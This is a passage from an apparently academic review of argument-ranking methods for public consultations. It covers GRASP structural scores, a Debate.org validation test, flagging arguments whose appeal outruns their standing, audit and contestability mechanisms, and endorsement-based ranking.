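Misra and colleagues tested whether structural scores predict what people find convincing. They began with 78,376 debates from Debate.org and kept 6,967 that had at least two rounds, enough votes and a clear winner. The side against the motion won 4,136 of these and the side in favour won 2,831.

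The inference model RoBERTa-large-MNLI estimated the probability that each argument contradicted each of the others, and these probabilities served as attack scores. GRASP then gave every argument a structural score. Misra and colleagues added up each side's scores and predicted that the side with the higher total would win the vote.

The predictions were right for 49.3% of the 5,717 held-out debates. The correlation between the difference in the sides' scores and the vote margin was −0.009. Misra and colleagues take these results as support for treating structural robustness and persuasive success as different targets.

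The test included enough debates that the true correlation is very probably within 0.04 of zero. But this result is informative only if the scores measured structure, and there are good reasons to doubt that they did.

The graph is the weakest part. RoBERTa is much older and smaller than the judges in the main experiments, and it was trained to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. An argument can undermine another without contradicting it. "Most customers walk" weakens the shopkeeper's objection, but both statements can be true, so a contradiction score could easily miss the attack. The check against iDebate's human rebuttals doesn't validate RoBERTa's scores, because it used the newer judge models. If RoBERTa's scores were mostly noise, GRASP's output would be too, and it would fail to predict votes even if structure and convincingness were closely related.

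Other formulas applied to the same graphs did no better. The h-categoriser, a count of attackers and the strongest single attack were each right about 51% of the time. This suggests that GRASP's formula was not the problem, but it doesn't show whether the graphs were bad or the targets really differed.

Another problem is that adding up scores by side rewards quantity. Ten arguments scoring 0.4 total 4.0 and beat three scoring 0.9, which total 2.7, even though a voter might decide the debate on one of those three. Voters also judge whole performances, whereas GRASP is meant to rank individual arguments.

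The accuracy figure should be compared with 59%, not 50%, because always guessing that the side against the motion won would have been right for 59% of the 6,967 debates. GRASP did about ten points worse than this rule, which ignores the arguments. That gap doesn't show that GRASP's scores pointed the wrong way, since guesses unrelated to the outcome would be right half the time if they chose each side equally often. But the structural methods did miss a simple pattern in the votes. Misra and colleagues did not run a convincingness model on the same debates, which would have shown how predictable the votes were.

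Li and colleagues predicted which side won in 2,606 Debate.org debates. Always choosing the side that won more often overall was right 62.6% of the time. A model using only features of argument structure reached 69.5%. Their full model, which also used the text, reached 77.3%, compared with 75.3% when the structural features were removed.

Their "structure" differs from GRASP's. It records whether each sentence states a fact, a value, a policy or personal testimony, and which sentences support others on the same side, but not attacks between the sides. Their results are therefore evidence against the broad claim that structure is unrelated to convincingness, but they don't show whether surviving attacks is related to it.

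A correlation of almost exactly zero would be surprising even if surviving objections and convincing people were quite different things. Voters who followed a debate should have given some credit for answering objections, and in the experiments by Petrović and colleagues, many people did rate an unattacked argument above attacked ones. It seems more likely that the graph failed to capture the debates than that survival and persuasiveness are completely unrelated.

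## Flagging arguments whose appeal exceeds their standing

An organiser can score every argument for both appeal and survival and look for large gaps between the two scores. Misra and colleagues suggest this in the conclusion of the GRASP paper. A convincingness model would choose which arguments participants see, and a structural ranking would run alongside it. The system would flag arguments that the two place far apart, "marking arguments whose appeal outpaces their dialectical support".

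Misra and colleagues make the suggestion in one sentence. They don't say how far apart the rankings must be or what should happen to a flagged argument, and they didn't build or test such a system. Nobody else appears to have done so either, although some earlier work comes close.

### Precedents

In *Quantitative Argumentation Debates with Votes for Opinion Polling*, Rago and Toni (2017) designed a poll that responds when a participant's vote on a statement doesn't match their votes on the arguments for and against it. The pollster maps which statements attack or support which, and participants vote on each one. Suppose someone disagrees that the UK should leave the EU, but agrees with one argument for leaving, that EU immigration policies are bad for the UK, and with none of the listed reasons to stay. The poll prompts them to explain, and they can correct either vote or add a missing reason,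 such as that membership is good for world peace.

This approach treats a mismatch as something to ask about, since the debate may be missing an argument. But the poll compares one person's votes with each other, not a crowd's preferences with a structural ranking, and Rago and Toni left testing the poll to future work.

Robinson and colleagues compared two rankings, one by appeal and one by results under formal debate rules, but they ranked debaters rather than arguments. They used the comparison to study language models, not to warn readers.

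### A working version

A minimal system needs five steps:

1. Score every argument with a convincingness model and with a structural formula.
2. Turn each score into a percentile. With n arguments, the one in place r gets (n − r) / (n − 1), so the top argument gets 1 and the bottom one gets 0.
3. Subtract the structural percentile from the appeal percentile.
4. Flag the argument if the gap is above a threshold fixed in advance, such as 0.5.
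5. Save the attack scores, the appeal scores, the formula's settings, the threshold and the versions of both models.

Percentiles are necessary because the raw scores have different scales. GRASP's strengths have no upper limit, while a convincingness model may produce scores between 0 and 1. But percentiles hide how close two scores are. If 20 of 40 arguments have almost the same structural score, a tiny change in one argument's score could move it by nearly half the percentile scale, so an organiser should look at the raw scores too.

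The four-argument graph from the GRASP paper can illustrate the calculation. Suppose a1 is the case for closing the high street. As before, a3 (the shopkeeper's objection) attacks a1, a4 (the survey showing that most customers walk) attacks a3, and a2 (a complaint that the survey took place on a sunny day) weakly attacks a4. The appeal scores are invented.

| Argument | Appeal score | Appeal percentile | Structural score | Structural percentile | Gap |
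|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1: close the street | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.839 | 0.67 | 0 |
| a2: the survey day was sunny | 0.40 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 | −1 |
| a3: driving customers would leave | 0.90 | 1 | 0.650 | 0 | +1 |
| a4: most customers walk | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.769 | 0.33 | 0 |

The shopkeeper's objection, a3, gets a flag because it is the most appealing argument and structurally the weakest. If the convincingness model fills a two-argument slate, residents will read a3 and a1 but not the survey that answers a3. The proposal is meant to catch this situation.

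The complaint about the weather, a2, has the opposite problem. It ranks first structurally but has the least appeal, so residents would probably never see it. It is less clear whether this matters, since a2 ranks first only because nobody has attacked it, and it does little damage to the survey.

a3 also ranks last with β at 0.25, so its flag doesn't depend on the exact size of GRASP's defence bonus. But the flag requires a graded formula, because Dung's grounded extension accepts a3.

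### What the combinations mean

| Appeal | Structural score | Likely meaning | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | People like the argument, and it has held up so far | Show it |
| High | Low | People like the argument, but it faces strong objections that nobody has fully answered | Flag it and check the objections |
| Low | High | The argument is dull or technical but sound, or it is peripheral and nobody bothered to attack it | Have someone read it before deciding |
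| Low | Low | The argument is weak, or its side is small and unpopular | Keep it available, and check for the second possibility |

A simple gap misses the case in the last row, because an unpopular minority's arguments can rank low on both measures and so have no gap.

The phrase "dialectical support" could mislead readers, because a structural score doesn't measure evidence. The shopkeeper might have five years of till receipts, and a3 would still get a flag if the judge model gave the survey's attack a high score. A fabricated statistic that nobody challenges would probably not get a flag. A notice beside a3 should therefore read something like "others have raised strong objections to this" and avoid the words "poorly supported".

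A flag does not mean that an argument is emotionally manipulative. In *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026), people rated how justified the emotional appeals in arguments were. Appeals with more logical support scored higher (a correlation of 0.59), but those without any still averaged between "slightly" and "partly" justified. Stronger appeals also tended to be rated slightly more justified (0.23). The researchers suggest that justification depends on whether an appeal's strength is in proportion to the situation. For example, a parent who reports that a car hit a child is making a reasonable emotional argument.

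### How many flags chance would produce

Even two completely unrelated rankings will sometimes place an argument far apart. In a large debate, the share of arguments whose appeal percentile exceeds their structural percentile by more than t would then be

(1 − t)² / 2

Each argument can be plotted in a unit square, with its appeal rank along one side and its structure rank along the other. If the two rankings are unrelated, the arguments spread evenly, and those whose appeal rank exceeds their structure rank by more than t fall in a corner triangle whose two short sides have length 1 − t. At a threshold of 0.5, the triangle covers 12.5% of the square, so the expected number of flags among 40 arguments is 5. Another 5 would have an equally large gap in the opposite direction. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces the expected number of flags to about 1.8, and a threshold of 0.8 reduces it to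 0.8.

The flags would cluster among the most appealing arguments, which are the ones people look at. In a pool of 40 with a threshold of 0.5, the most appealing argument is flagged if it ranks 21st or lower structurally. If the two rankings are unrelated, the chance of this is 50%, and the fifth most appealing argument has a 40% chance of being flagged. A slate of the five most appealing arguments would then carry an average of 2.25 flags.

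These flags may be correct. If appeal and survival are unrelated, even perfect measurements of both will produce about five flags per pool. A structural ranking made of random numbers will also produce about five, so the number of flags is no evidence that the system works.

The evidence suggests that an organiser should expect something near the chance rate. Misra and colleagues found almost no correlation between structural scores and votes, although their graphs were probably poor. *Have You Been Convinced?* reports a weak link in 500 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. A gradual semantics predicted whether the poster would change their mind with an AUC of 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5.

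Kialo's debates also show a slight link between an argument's votes and its standing. *Ranking comment sorting policies in online debates* (Young, Joglekar and colleagues, 2021) determined which arguments win in 4,365 debate trees under a version of Dung's rules that includes support. It then measured how well a reader who stops partway would identify the winners, using an overlap score from 0 to 1. When the reader followed each thread and took the replies with the best votes first, the average overlap was about 0.44, compared with 0.43 for taking the oldest replies first. Kialo's votes are meant to reflect truth and relevance as well as persuasiveness, so the link between appeal alone and standing could be even weaker.

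The flagging rule also picks out two of the 22 debaters in the study by Robinson and colleagues, because their appeal percentile is more than 0.5 above their percentile for formal results. Both are set-ups that combine several agents with a store of example arguments, one running on GPT-4o and one on Grok 3. Two students have an equally large gap in the other direction. If the two rankings were unrelated, an average of three debaters would have a gap this large in each direction. Robinson and colleagues call these reversals the most striking pattern in their results, but they acknowledge that they did not test whether chance could explain it.

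The choice of judge model adds more noise. GRASP rankings from two judges have a rank correlation of 0.78 in the pools, which implies a root mean square difference of about eight places. With a threshold of 0.5, a flag requires a difference of at least 20 places between an argument's rank by appeal and its rank by standing, so a flag that only just qualifies could easily disappear with another judge. Using several judges and keeping only the flags that most of them produce would help, but each extra judge has to score every pair again.

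### Why a sound argument might get a flag

A wrong attack score is enough to create a flag. In the four-argument graph, let w be the score of a2's attack on the survey, a4. With the same settings as before, the shopkeeper's objection has a strength of

s(a3) = (1 + w) / 2

At the original w of 0.3, this gives 0.650, which puts a3 last. If the judge had scored the complaint about the weather at 0.52, a3 would get 0.760 and rank second, just above a1. Its gap would fall from 1 to 0.33, and it would no longer be flagged. Nobody can be confident that 0.3 is right and 0.52 is wrong, so whoever reviews a flag should check how much the decisive attack scores would have to change to remove it.

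A missing reply has the same effect. Suppose another resident points out that the customers who drive spend the most, and the judge scores this as an attack of 0.6 on the survey (a4). If nothing attacks the new argument, the total attack on a4 from unattacked arguments rises to 0.9, and the strength of the shopkeeper's objection (a3) rises to 0.950. The objection gains strength because one more person decided to write in, even though the objection itself hasn't changed.

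In *Who has the last word?*, Boschi, Young and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in trees of replies. In their model of hostile debates, where most replies are attacks, the unanswered arguments at the ends of threads make an argument's chance of acceptance under Dung's rules rise and fall from one level of the tree to the next. Unanswered arguments also had a strong influence in Kialo debates. Leaving them out of the count of accepted arguments didn't remove their influence on the rest. In a consultation, the most recent submissions have had the least time to attract replies, so the arguments they attack are especially likely to get an undeserved flag.

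Arguments from small minorities are also at risk of being flagged. In the earlier example of 5 arguments against 35, a minority argument can rank no higher than 36th, so any that is among the 16 most appealing will get a flag. This could be the worst failure, because it would attach warnings to a minority's most effective arguments. The organiser could recompute the structural percentiles within each side and see whether the flag remains.

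The error can also lie in the convincingness model, which may reflect crowd workers' tastes more than residents'. The argument then gets flagged even though residents don't find it that appealing. Such a flag is fairly harmless if the organiser only wants to protect readers from being misled, but it still casts doubt on somebody's argument without good reason.

Flagging the arguments with the largest gaps makes all these errors more common among the flagged arguments than in the debate as a whole, because a gap is more likely to be large if the convincingness model scored the argument too high and the structural ranking placed it too low. The flags with the largest gaps therefore need the most checking.

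### Showing, annotating or demoting

An organiser could show the flags only to staff, show them to participants as well, or move flagged arguments down the list. The evidence on how readers respond to flags comes mainly from warnings about misinformation. It may not apply well here, because saying that a claim is false is much stronger than saying that an argument faces objections.

Research on content labels suggests that flags should be worded carefully. In an experiment in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, every label lowered people's belief in a post's claims. "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23, and "AI-Generated", which describes only the image's origin, by 0.14. Readers might likewise treat a neutral notice such as "contested" as a reason to disbelieve an argument. However, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived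 Accuracy* reports that labeling content as AI-generated had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people found misinformation, or on whether they would share it.

Labels also affect unlabeled items. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* describes the implied truth effect, in which readers take the absence of a warning as a sign that somebody has checked an item. If two of five arguments are flagged, the other three could gain unearned credibility, even if one contains a fabricated statistic that nobody challenged.

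Vague labels seem to work less well than specific ones. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* notes that "disputed" works less well than "rated false", and that a label seems to work better right after the content than before or beside it. *The influence of fake news on face-trait learning* cites an experiment in which explaining why a post had a label increased the label's influence. The effect may not last, however, since *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports that warnings about fake news help briefly but that partisan bias returns with time.

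These findings support showing the objection itself. Below the shopkeeper's argument, the slate could print the objection from the survey, followed by the best answer to that objection. The attack matrix already contains the scores needed to select both. If the slate prints the strongest objection below every argument, no argument looks specially approved, and readers can judge each objection for themselves. Staff would then use the gap between the two rankings mainly to decide which arguments to check first.

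The main drawback is that the slate becomes two or three times as long. Someone should also check the objections the system selects, because the judges in the iDebate test often failed to pick out the human-written rebuttal.

Demotion is much harder to justify. If the system moved a3 to the bottom of the list, the two-argument slate would contain the survey and the case for closing the street. Residents would read a reply to an objection they had never seen, and nothing would alert them to the change. Demotion would also make the structural ranking decide the slate instead of just checking it, so errors in the ranking would have far more influence.

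Before a consultation closes, the organiser can also ask people for a reply, much as Rago and Toni's poll does. The shopkeeper, and anyone else who endorsed the objection, could receive a message: "Another resident reports that most customers walk. Do you have an answer?" This is probably the best use of a flag, because it lets people supply a missing defence instead of penalising the argument for lacking one. The message should also let people reply that the survey doesn't undermine their point, which could reveal that an attack score is wrong. Rago and Toni assume that the links between arguments are correct and leave such disagreements for future work.

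### How to test the flags

Misra and colleagues leave human studies that separate structural robustness from persuasiveness to future work. Testing the flags would require such a study, using debates written by people. StructDebate is poorly suited to this because its arguments are all in the same plain style.

Suppose researchers collect 1,000 arguments from the more appealing half of the arguments in such debates, since only these can be flagged at a threshold of 0.5. Ordinary readers rate how convincing each argument is, and their ratings are also used to check the convincingness model. Subject experts then read each argument with its objections and replies, without seeing any scores, votes or flags. They rate separately how well the argument withstands the objections, how good its evidence is and whether it is true. Only the rating of how well it withstands objections measures what a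 structural score is meant to capture.

The experts may be swayed by good writing too. The researchers could check for this with a method from *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, which compares 893 pairs of arguments that share a context but differ in the strength of their emotional appeal. If experts rate the survival of two paired arguments differently when the reasoning is the same, their ratings are not a reliable measure of reasoning alone. At least two experts should rate each argument, because a system cannot be expected to agree with the experts more than they agree with each other.

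An argument is overrated if readers find it convincing but experts judge that it does not withstand the objections to it. Precision and recall measure how well the flags work. Precision is the share of flagged arguments that are overrated, and recall is the share of overrated arguments that are flagged. If 200 of 1,000 arguments are overrated and the system flags 250, including 120 of the overrated ones, its precision is 48% and its recall is 60%. Flagging 250 arguments at random would give a precision of about 20% and a recall of about 25%.

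Beating random flags is a low bar, so the researchers should also give several simpler methods the same 250 flags:

- Total incoming attack. GRASP's rankings follow it so closely that the defence bonus may add nothing useful here.
- A fact-check. It looks for false claims, not unanswered objections, so the main interest is in how many overrated arguments each method catches that the other misses. Misra and colleagues themselves recommend pairing GRASP with factual verification.
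- A direct question to a language model, which reads the debate and says whether an argument leaves a serious objection unanswered, and which one.

The most important alternative is to ask a model the question directly. This takes 40 calls for a pool of 40 arguments, compared with 1,560 for the attack matrix. *Have You Been Convinced?* offers slight evidence for graphs, because two models given the ChangeMyView discussions directly predicted changes of mind no better than chance. But these were small open models, the task was different, and the graph-based system did only slightly better. A strong current model, asked directly, might well match or beat the flags.

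A separate trial should measure how annotations affect readers. Researchers could randomly assign people to see a slate with no annotations, with bare flags, or with the strongest objection printed under every argument. A good annotation would lower readers' ratings of the overrated arguments without lowering their ratings of arguments flagged by mistake. The researchers should repeat the measurements some weeks later, in case the effect fades as it does with warnings about fake news.

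## Tracing and contesting one argument's place

Suppose the shopkeeper learns that the objection about customers who drive ranks last of four arguments and carries a flag, and thinks this is a mistake. To contest it, they need to find the input that put the objection there and someone with the authority to correct it.

### The audit record

A person who distrusts the organiser should be able to repeat the whole calculation. The record needs to include the exact text of every argument, including duplicates that the organiser merged, and the judge model's version and prompt. It also needs to include every attack score, the formula, its parameters and the rule for when the calculation stops. Anyone can then rebuild the ranking on a laptop without calling a model.

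The record has to include the scores themselves because the organiser may not be able to reproduce them. A judge can give a different answer the second time, and companies withdraw models. Misra and colleagues lost access to one of their judges before their test on human rebuttals.

Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, give sample records from a different field, the labelling of data from heating and cooling equipment. Language models write arguments for and against each label, and a person reviews them. For each argument, the record holds the model version, prompt version, source document, and the argument's strength before and after the review. An auditor can recompute the chosen label from these stored values. Akhtar and Freeman point out that being able to reconstruct a decision doesn't make it correct.

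### Dividing a result among the other arguments

The four arguments are the case for closing the street (a1), a complaint that the survey took place on a sunny day (a2), the shopkeeper's objection (a3) and the survey showing that most customers walk (a4). With α at 1 and β at 0.5, the shopkeeper's objection has a strength of 0.650. Without the other three arguments, its strength would be 1, so together they lower it by 0.35.

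A contribution score measures how much another argument is responsible for such a result. The simplest kind removes argument x from the graph and recomputes:

contribution of x to j = s(j) − s(j with x removed)

Without the survey, the objection would score 1, so the survey's contribution is 0.65 − 1 = −0.35. Without the complaint about the weather, the survey would be at full strength and the objection would score 0.5, so the complaint contributes +0.15. The two contributions add up to −0.20, although the objection's score fell by 0.35.

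Shapley values, which come from game theory, do add up to the total. The calculation adds the other arguments to the debate one at a time and averages each argument's effect over every possible order. If the survey comes first, it lowers the objection from 1 to 0.5, and the complaint then raises it to 0.65. If the complaint comes first, it changes nothing, and the survey then lowers the objection from 1 to 0.65.

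| Contribution to the objection (a3) | By removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Survey (a4) | −0.35 | −0.425 |
| Complaint about the weather (a2) | +0.15 | +0.075 |
| Case for closure (a1) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −0.20 | −0.35 |

The removal score is easier for the shopkeeper to understand because it shows what would have happened if nobody had sent in the survey. Shapley values are better for an organiser who wants to account for the whole loss.

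*Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) extends both measures to groups of arguments and shows why a list of single contributions can mislead. In one of the paper's graphs, two arguments each lower a third argument's strength, yet together they raise it. A participant who had made the third argument and read only the separate contributions would wrongly conclude that the other two together weakened it.

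Grouping arguments also reduces the computation needed for Shapley values. In a pool of 40 arguments, calculating the exact effect of one argument on the contested argument's rank requires going through about 275 billion combinations of the remaining 38. If the organiser sorts the 39 arguments other than the contested one into six themes and treats each theme as a single unit, each theme requires only 32 combinations. The participant then learns which theme lowered the contested argument's rank, but not which argument within that theme.

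### Finding what would reverse the order

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have led to a different result. The shopkeeper might say that the survey doesn't answer the objection, because it counted visits and the objection is about lost sales. If a reviewer agrees and deletes the survey's attack on the objection (a3), the objection has no attackers left and its score rises from 0.650 to 1. The case for closure loses its defender, and its score falls from 0.839 to 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. The objection moves from last place to a tie for first, and the case for closure drops from second place to last.

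The deletion removes the objection's flag but adds one to the case for closure. That argument has an appeal percentile of 0.67 and now a structural percentile of 0, so the gap exceeds the threshold of 0.5.

The reviewer might decide that the survey is a partial answer and lower the score without deleting it. If x is the new score, the two strengths are

s(a3) = (1 + 0.15x) / (1 + 0.769x)

s(a1) = (1 + 0.385x) / (1 + s(a3))

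The survey stays at 0.769 and the complaint at 1, so the order depends only on x.

| Score of the survey's attack (x) | Order | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.79 | a2, a1, a4, a3 | Objection |
| 0.67 to 0.79 | a2, a4, a1, a3 | Objection |
| 0.52 to 0.67 | a2, a4, a3, a1 | Objection and case for closure |
| Below 0.52 | a2, a3, a4, a1 | Case for closure |

The shopkeeper therefore only has to show that the survey deserves a score of about 0.5 or less, not that it is irrelevant. The reviewer can also see from the table that the choice between 0.5 and 0.6 decides whether the objection keeps its flag, while the choice between 0.9 and 1.0 makes no difference.

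When an organiser runs the analysis twice, an argument may also drop below another in the second run. Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2025), in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, trace such reversals to the arguments that changed. In their example, an agent prefers selling a commodity (strength 4) to buying it (strength 2). An update then raises the initial strength of an existing argument, a, and adds two arguments, d and e. After the update, buying has strength 2 and selling has strength 0.

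Either the change to a or the addition of e would have ended selling's lead on its own, so each is a sufficient explanation. Undoing the change to a now would leave buying and selling tied at 1, but removing e would put selling ahead again, by 4 to 2, so e is the counterfactual explanation. A participant who wants to know what caused a drop is asking for a sufficient explanation, while one who wants the drop reversed needs a counterfactual one.

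### Working back from a desired result

A participant can also start from the ranking they want and ask which inputs would produce it. Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) do this with initial strengths (base scores) in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*. Their method takes a desired ranking and a list of arguments whose initial strengths may change, then looks for new values that produce that ranking. The best solution has the smallest total change.

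In the earlier DF-QuAD example, the case for closure had a base score of 0.5 and a final score of 0.5 × 0.875, or 0.438, which put it behind three unattacked arguments at 0.5. To beat them, it would have needed a base score above 0.5 / 0.875, or 0.571. If the base scores came from votes, its supporters would know how much more support it needed.

Sometimes no solution exists. For example, under common formulas, if two arguments have the same attackers and supporters, changing the strengths of other arguments can never reverse their order. A search can also fail when a solution might exist. Kampik and colleagues tested their search on random layered graphs of 59 to 104 arguments, and it nearly always succeeded when every initial strength could change. When only those in the middle layers could change, it succeeded on 83% to 87% of graphs when it had to order three arguments, but on only 24%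 to 33% when it had to order eight. Most participants would want their argument to overtake one or two particular others, which should be easier.

GRASP has no base scores, so changing initial strengths is no use. In the street graph, starting the calculation from other values would lead to the same result. The attack scores are the inputs to change.

Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, provide a method for this, although they designed it for other formulas. For each link in the graph, they calculate how quickly an argument's strength changes as the link's score changes:

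sensitivity of j to a link with score w = [s(j) with w + ε − s(j) with w] / ε, for a very small ε

An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the scores in proportion to these sensitivities until the argument reaches the desired strength. In tests on random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, it succeeded every time, taking under 1.5 seconds on average.

The shopkeeper's objection has a sensitivity of about −0.2 to the survey's attack and 0.5 to the weather complaint's attack on the survey. Raising the complaint's score by 0.1 would therefore help the objection more than twice as much as lowering the survey's score by 0.1. To get the flag removed, the shopkeeper could get the survey's score lowered from 1.0 to about 0.52, or the complaint's score raised from 0.3 to about 0.52. The second change is smaller and wouldn't lead to a flag on the case for closure, but it isn't necessarily better justified,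 since one sunny day may be a weak reason to doubt a survey.

Yin and colleagues also calculate the range of strengths that an argument can reach. If only the scores of existing attacks can change, the objection's strength stays between 0.5 and 1, so the shopkeeper can at most get it to tie with an unattacked argument.

These calculations are simplest when attacks never form a circle. The theory in all four papers either assumes this or works best when it holds, but a dense attack matrix contains many circles. An organiser can still change one stored score at a time and rerun the formula. For 40 arguments, that takes 1,560 quick calculations and no new model calls, provided the scores converge each time.

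GRASP's defence bonus could cause a participant to lose places after a successful appeal. At the main settings, an argument can score above 1 if its only attacker has a strong reply. If its author challenges the attack and the reviewer deletes it, the score falls to 1. An organiser who wants people to use the appeals process should choose a formula or a β that prevents this.

### Who may change a score

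Misra and colleagues write that users can "inspect, revise, or replace" the attack scores before GRASP combines them, but don't specify which users. If participants could edit scores themselves, the shopkeeper would delete the survey's attack and the survey's author would restore it.

It makes sense to let anyone add an argument but leave changes to scores to a reviewer, because a new argument gives other people a reason they can answer, unlike a changed score. Several systems already allow additions. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a web application in which users can add attackers and supporters to a graph that a language model has built, or adjust the base scores. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) gives the example of a physician who adds that a patient has a contraindication, which may overturn a recommended treatment when the system recalculates. In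 the street debate, the shopkeeper could add that the survey ignored spending. The judge would then score the new argument like any other, which takes 80 new scores in a pool of 40.

Reviewers have more control in Akhtar and Freeman's system, where they can accept, reject, modify or add arguments, and the system recalculates the scores after each change. In one invented case, an air-handling unit has a fault, and the models' arguments give a drifting sensor a slightly higher score (0.907) than a loose damper linkage (0.839). The reviewer rejects an argument based on a service bulletin, because the bulletin doesn't cover this unit's serial number, and adds that a technician had already replaced the sensor without fixing the fault. The sensor's score falls to −1.016, and the loose linkage now ranks first.

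The log gives each of these actions a sequence number, the reviewer's identity and a reason, and keeps the rejected argument. A log entry for the shopkeeper's appeal could look like this, if the reviewer decides on a score of 0.5:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sequence number | 1 |
| Raised by | The shopkeeper |
| Decided by | A named reviewer |
| Input | The survey's attack on the objection (a4 on a3) |
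| Change | 1.0 to 0.5 |
| Reason | The survey counted visits, but the objection is about sales |
| Effect on the objection (a3) | 0.650 to 0.776, from fourth place to second |
| Effect on the case for closure (a1) | 0.839 to 0.671, from second place to fourth |

Nobody should be able to alter an entry after it is logged. Akhtar and Freeman recommend a log that database users can add to but not edit or delete from. They haven't built this part, and in the existing code a second edit to an argument overwrites the first. That may be tolerable for a building's maintenance records, but in a public consultation a reviewer could change a score twice and leave no trace of the first change.

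The last row of the entry shows that an appeal affects people who took no part in it. The resident who argued for closure has dropped two places and gained a flag because of the score given to another participant's attack on a third participant's argument. The organiser should notify anyone whose argument drops substantially and let them respond before the change takes effect.

Showing reviewers the recalculated ranking after each change may also tempt them to keep editing until it looks right, and the tools that work back from a desired result would show them exactly which edits to make. It is safer to show reviewers only the two arguments and the challenge, then reveal the effect on the ranking after the new score is logged.

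Appeals can introduce bias, because people will challenge scores that hurt them but not equally wrong scores that help them. Confident and persistent participants will therefore gain places. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) notes that existing methods mostly let people contest individual outputs rather than the general model that produces them. If the judge overrated the survey because it overrates surveys in general, correcting only that score is unfair to everyone else whose argument was attacked with a survey. The reviewer should check similar attacks throughout the matrix.

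### Too many scores to read

The strongest reason to doubt all this is that a ranking can be open to inspection without being understandable. Nobody will read 1,560 scores, but a participant can't safely read only some of them, because in a dense graph almost every score can affect every argument's strength, at least slightly.

Contesting a rank would be harder in practice than in the four-argument graph, where one score decides the order because each argument has at most one attacker. In the stop-and-frisk debate, one judge found ten attacks on the argument for warrants, with scores totaling 4.22. Deleting an average attack would reduce that total by only a tenth. A participant in such a debate might have to win several appeals to gain a few places, and many people would give up before then.

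Still, participants don't need to read the whole matrix to check their own argument. In a pool of 40, the attacks on one argument fill a single column of 39 scores, which takes about 40 minutes to read at a minute per pair. The organiser can shorten this by showing only the few largest contributions, which works well if two or three attacks account for most of the total. If ten attacks matter about equally, the top three explain less than a third of the result, so the display should show how much of the total it covers.

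It should show the strengths as well as the ranks. In another of Akhtar and Freeman's examples, two labels have scores of 0.045 and 0.044, and the system displays them as 1.00 and 0.99. They warn that a reviewer could mistake this near tie for high confidence. A participant could likewise mistake a gap of ten places for a large difference in strength.

Reviewers can check the matrix as a whole by reading a random sample of its scores. If they read 59 scores and find no serious mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the scores are seriously wrong. That takes about an hour, compared with 26 hours for the full matrix. But 5% of 1,560 is 78 scores, so a clean sample doesn't justify refusing an individual appeal, and it wouldn't reveal a small bias against one side.

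The organiser can also have several judges score the debate and publish each argument's range of places. Six judges would need 9,360 scores for a pool of 40 arguments. The argument for warrants came first or second with all six judges, so its author has little to dispute. If an argument in 18th place has a range from 10th to 26th, its exact place means very little, and its author has little reason to appeal just to overtake the argument in 15th. A narrow range can mislead, since judges can share a mistake. All six put the argument about blockchain voting in the top three, even though it hardly touches the main dispute.

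It remains unclear whether any of these explanations help people find errors. Yin and colleagues tested their method on synthetic graphs, and Akhtar and Freeman have not measured how theirs affects reviewers' workload or decision quality. The closest evidence comes from studies of whether argument graphs help people follow the principles behind the formulas, and their results are mixed.

Explanations may also make people less careful. Akhtar and Freeman cite research showing that people often accept automated recommendations with little scrutiny, and a tidy list of three contributions might encourage this. Researchers could test this by planting wrong scores in a matrix and asking people to look for them, showing some people the full column and others only the largest contributions. They should count both the planted errors that people find and the correct scores that they wrongly dispute,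 since an explanation that makes people suspicious of everything would not help a reviewer.

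## Ranking by participants' endorsements without reading the text

A judge model that had read the arguments produced all the scores that the shopkeeper could dispute. Syed and colleagues would avoid such disputes by keeping models out of the ranking step. In their view, a model must not decide which arguments people see, but it may help someone write an argument or suggest labels for the reasons in it, because the author can correct the result before anyone else relies on it.

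Grossi similarly argues that people should be able to replicate the computation behind a democratic decision, and considers this infeasible for a language model with trillions of parameters. A simpler algorithm that does the job approximately may therefore be preferable even if a language model does it better, except for frequent, low-stakes decisions. Open-weight models weaken the argument about replication, but not the objection that nobody can trace a model's ranking to particular inputs.

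### The endorsement rule

In the polls that Syed and colleagues design, people vote for or against a proposal and can cite an argument as their reason. Each citation counts as an endorsement. People can also link two arguments by claiming that one reinforces or rebuts the other. The rule then ranks each side's arguments by this score:

score(j) = E(j) + u × Σ w(j, k) × E(k) + v × Σ w(j, m) × E(m)

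E is the number of endorsements an argument has. The first sum covers every argument k that j reinforces, and the second covers every argument m that j rebuts. The weight of a link is w, and u and v set how much each kind of link counts.

An argument moves up the ranking because the arguments it responds to are popular, not because links point to it. Replies to popular objections therefore move up, which helps voters who are about to accept those objections.

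In their example, a city asks whether to extend its night buses to the outer districts. With u and v at 0.5 and every w at 1, the supporting side scores as follows.

| Argument for the extension | Endorsements | Link | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift workers are stranded after 11 p.m. | 46 | None | 46 |
| Night buses reduce drink-driving crashes | 31 | Rebuts "the depot would be noisy" (9) | 31 + 4.5 = 35.5 |
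| The city can use the same vehicles, so the extra cost is small | 12 | Rebuts "school repairs need the money" (39) | 12 + 19.5 = 31.5 |
| Shift workers mostly have low incomes | 4 | Reinforces the first argument (46) | 4 + 23 = 27 |
| Fewer cars at night would lower emissions | 3 | None | 3 |

If the slate has room for two arguments per side, voters see the first two. The links change the order only on the opposing side. The argument that demand in the outer districts is very low has 28 endorsements and rebuts the point about stranded workers, so it scores 28 + 23 = 51. It overtakes the argument about school repairs, which has 39 endorsements and no links of its own.

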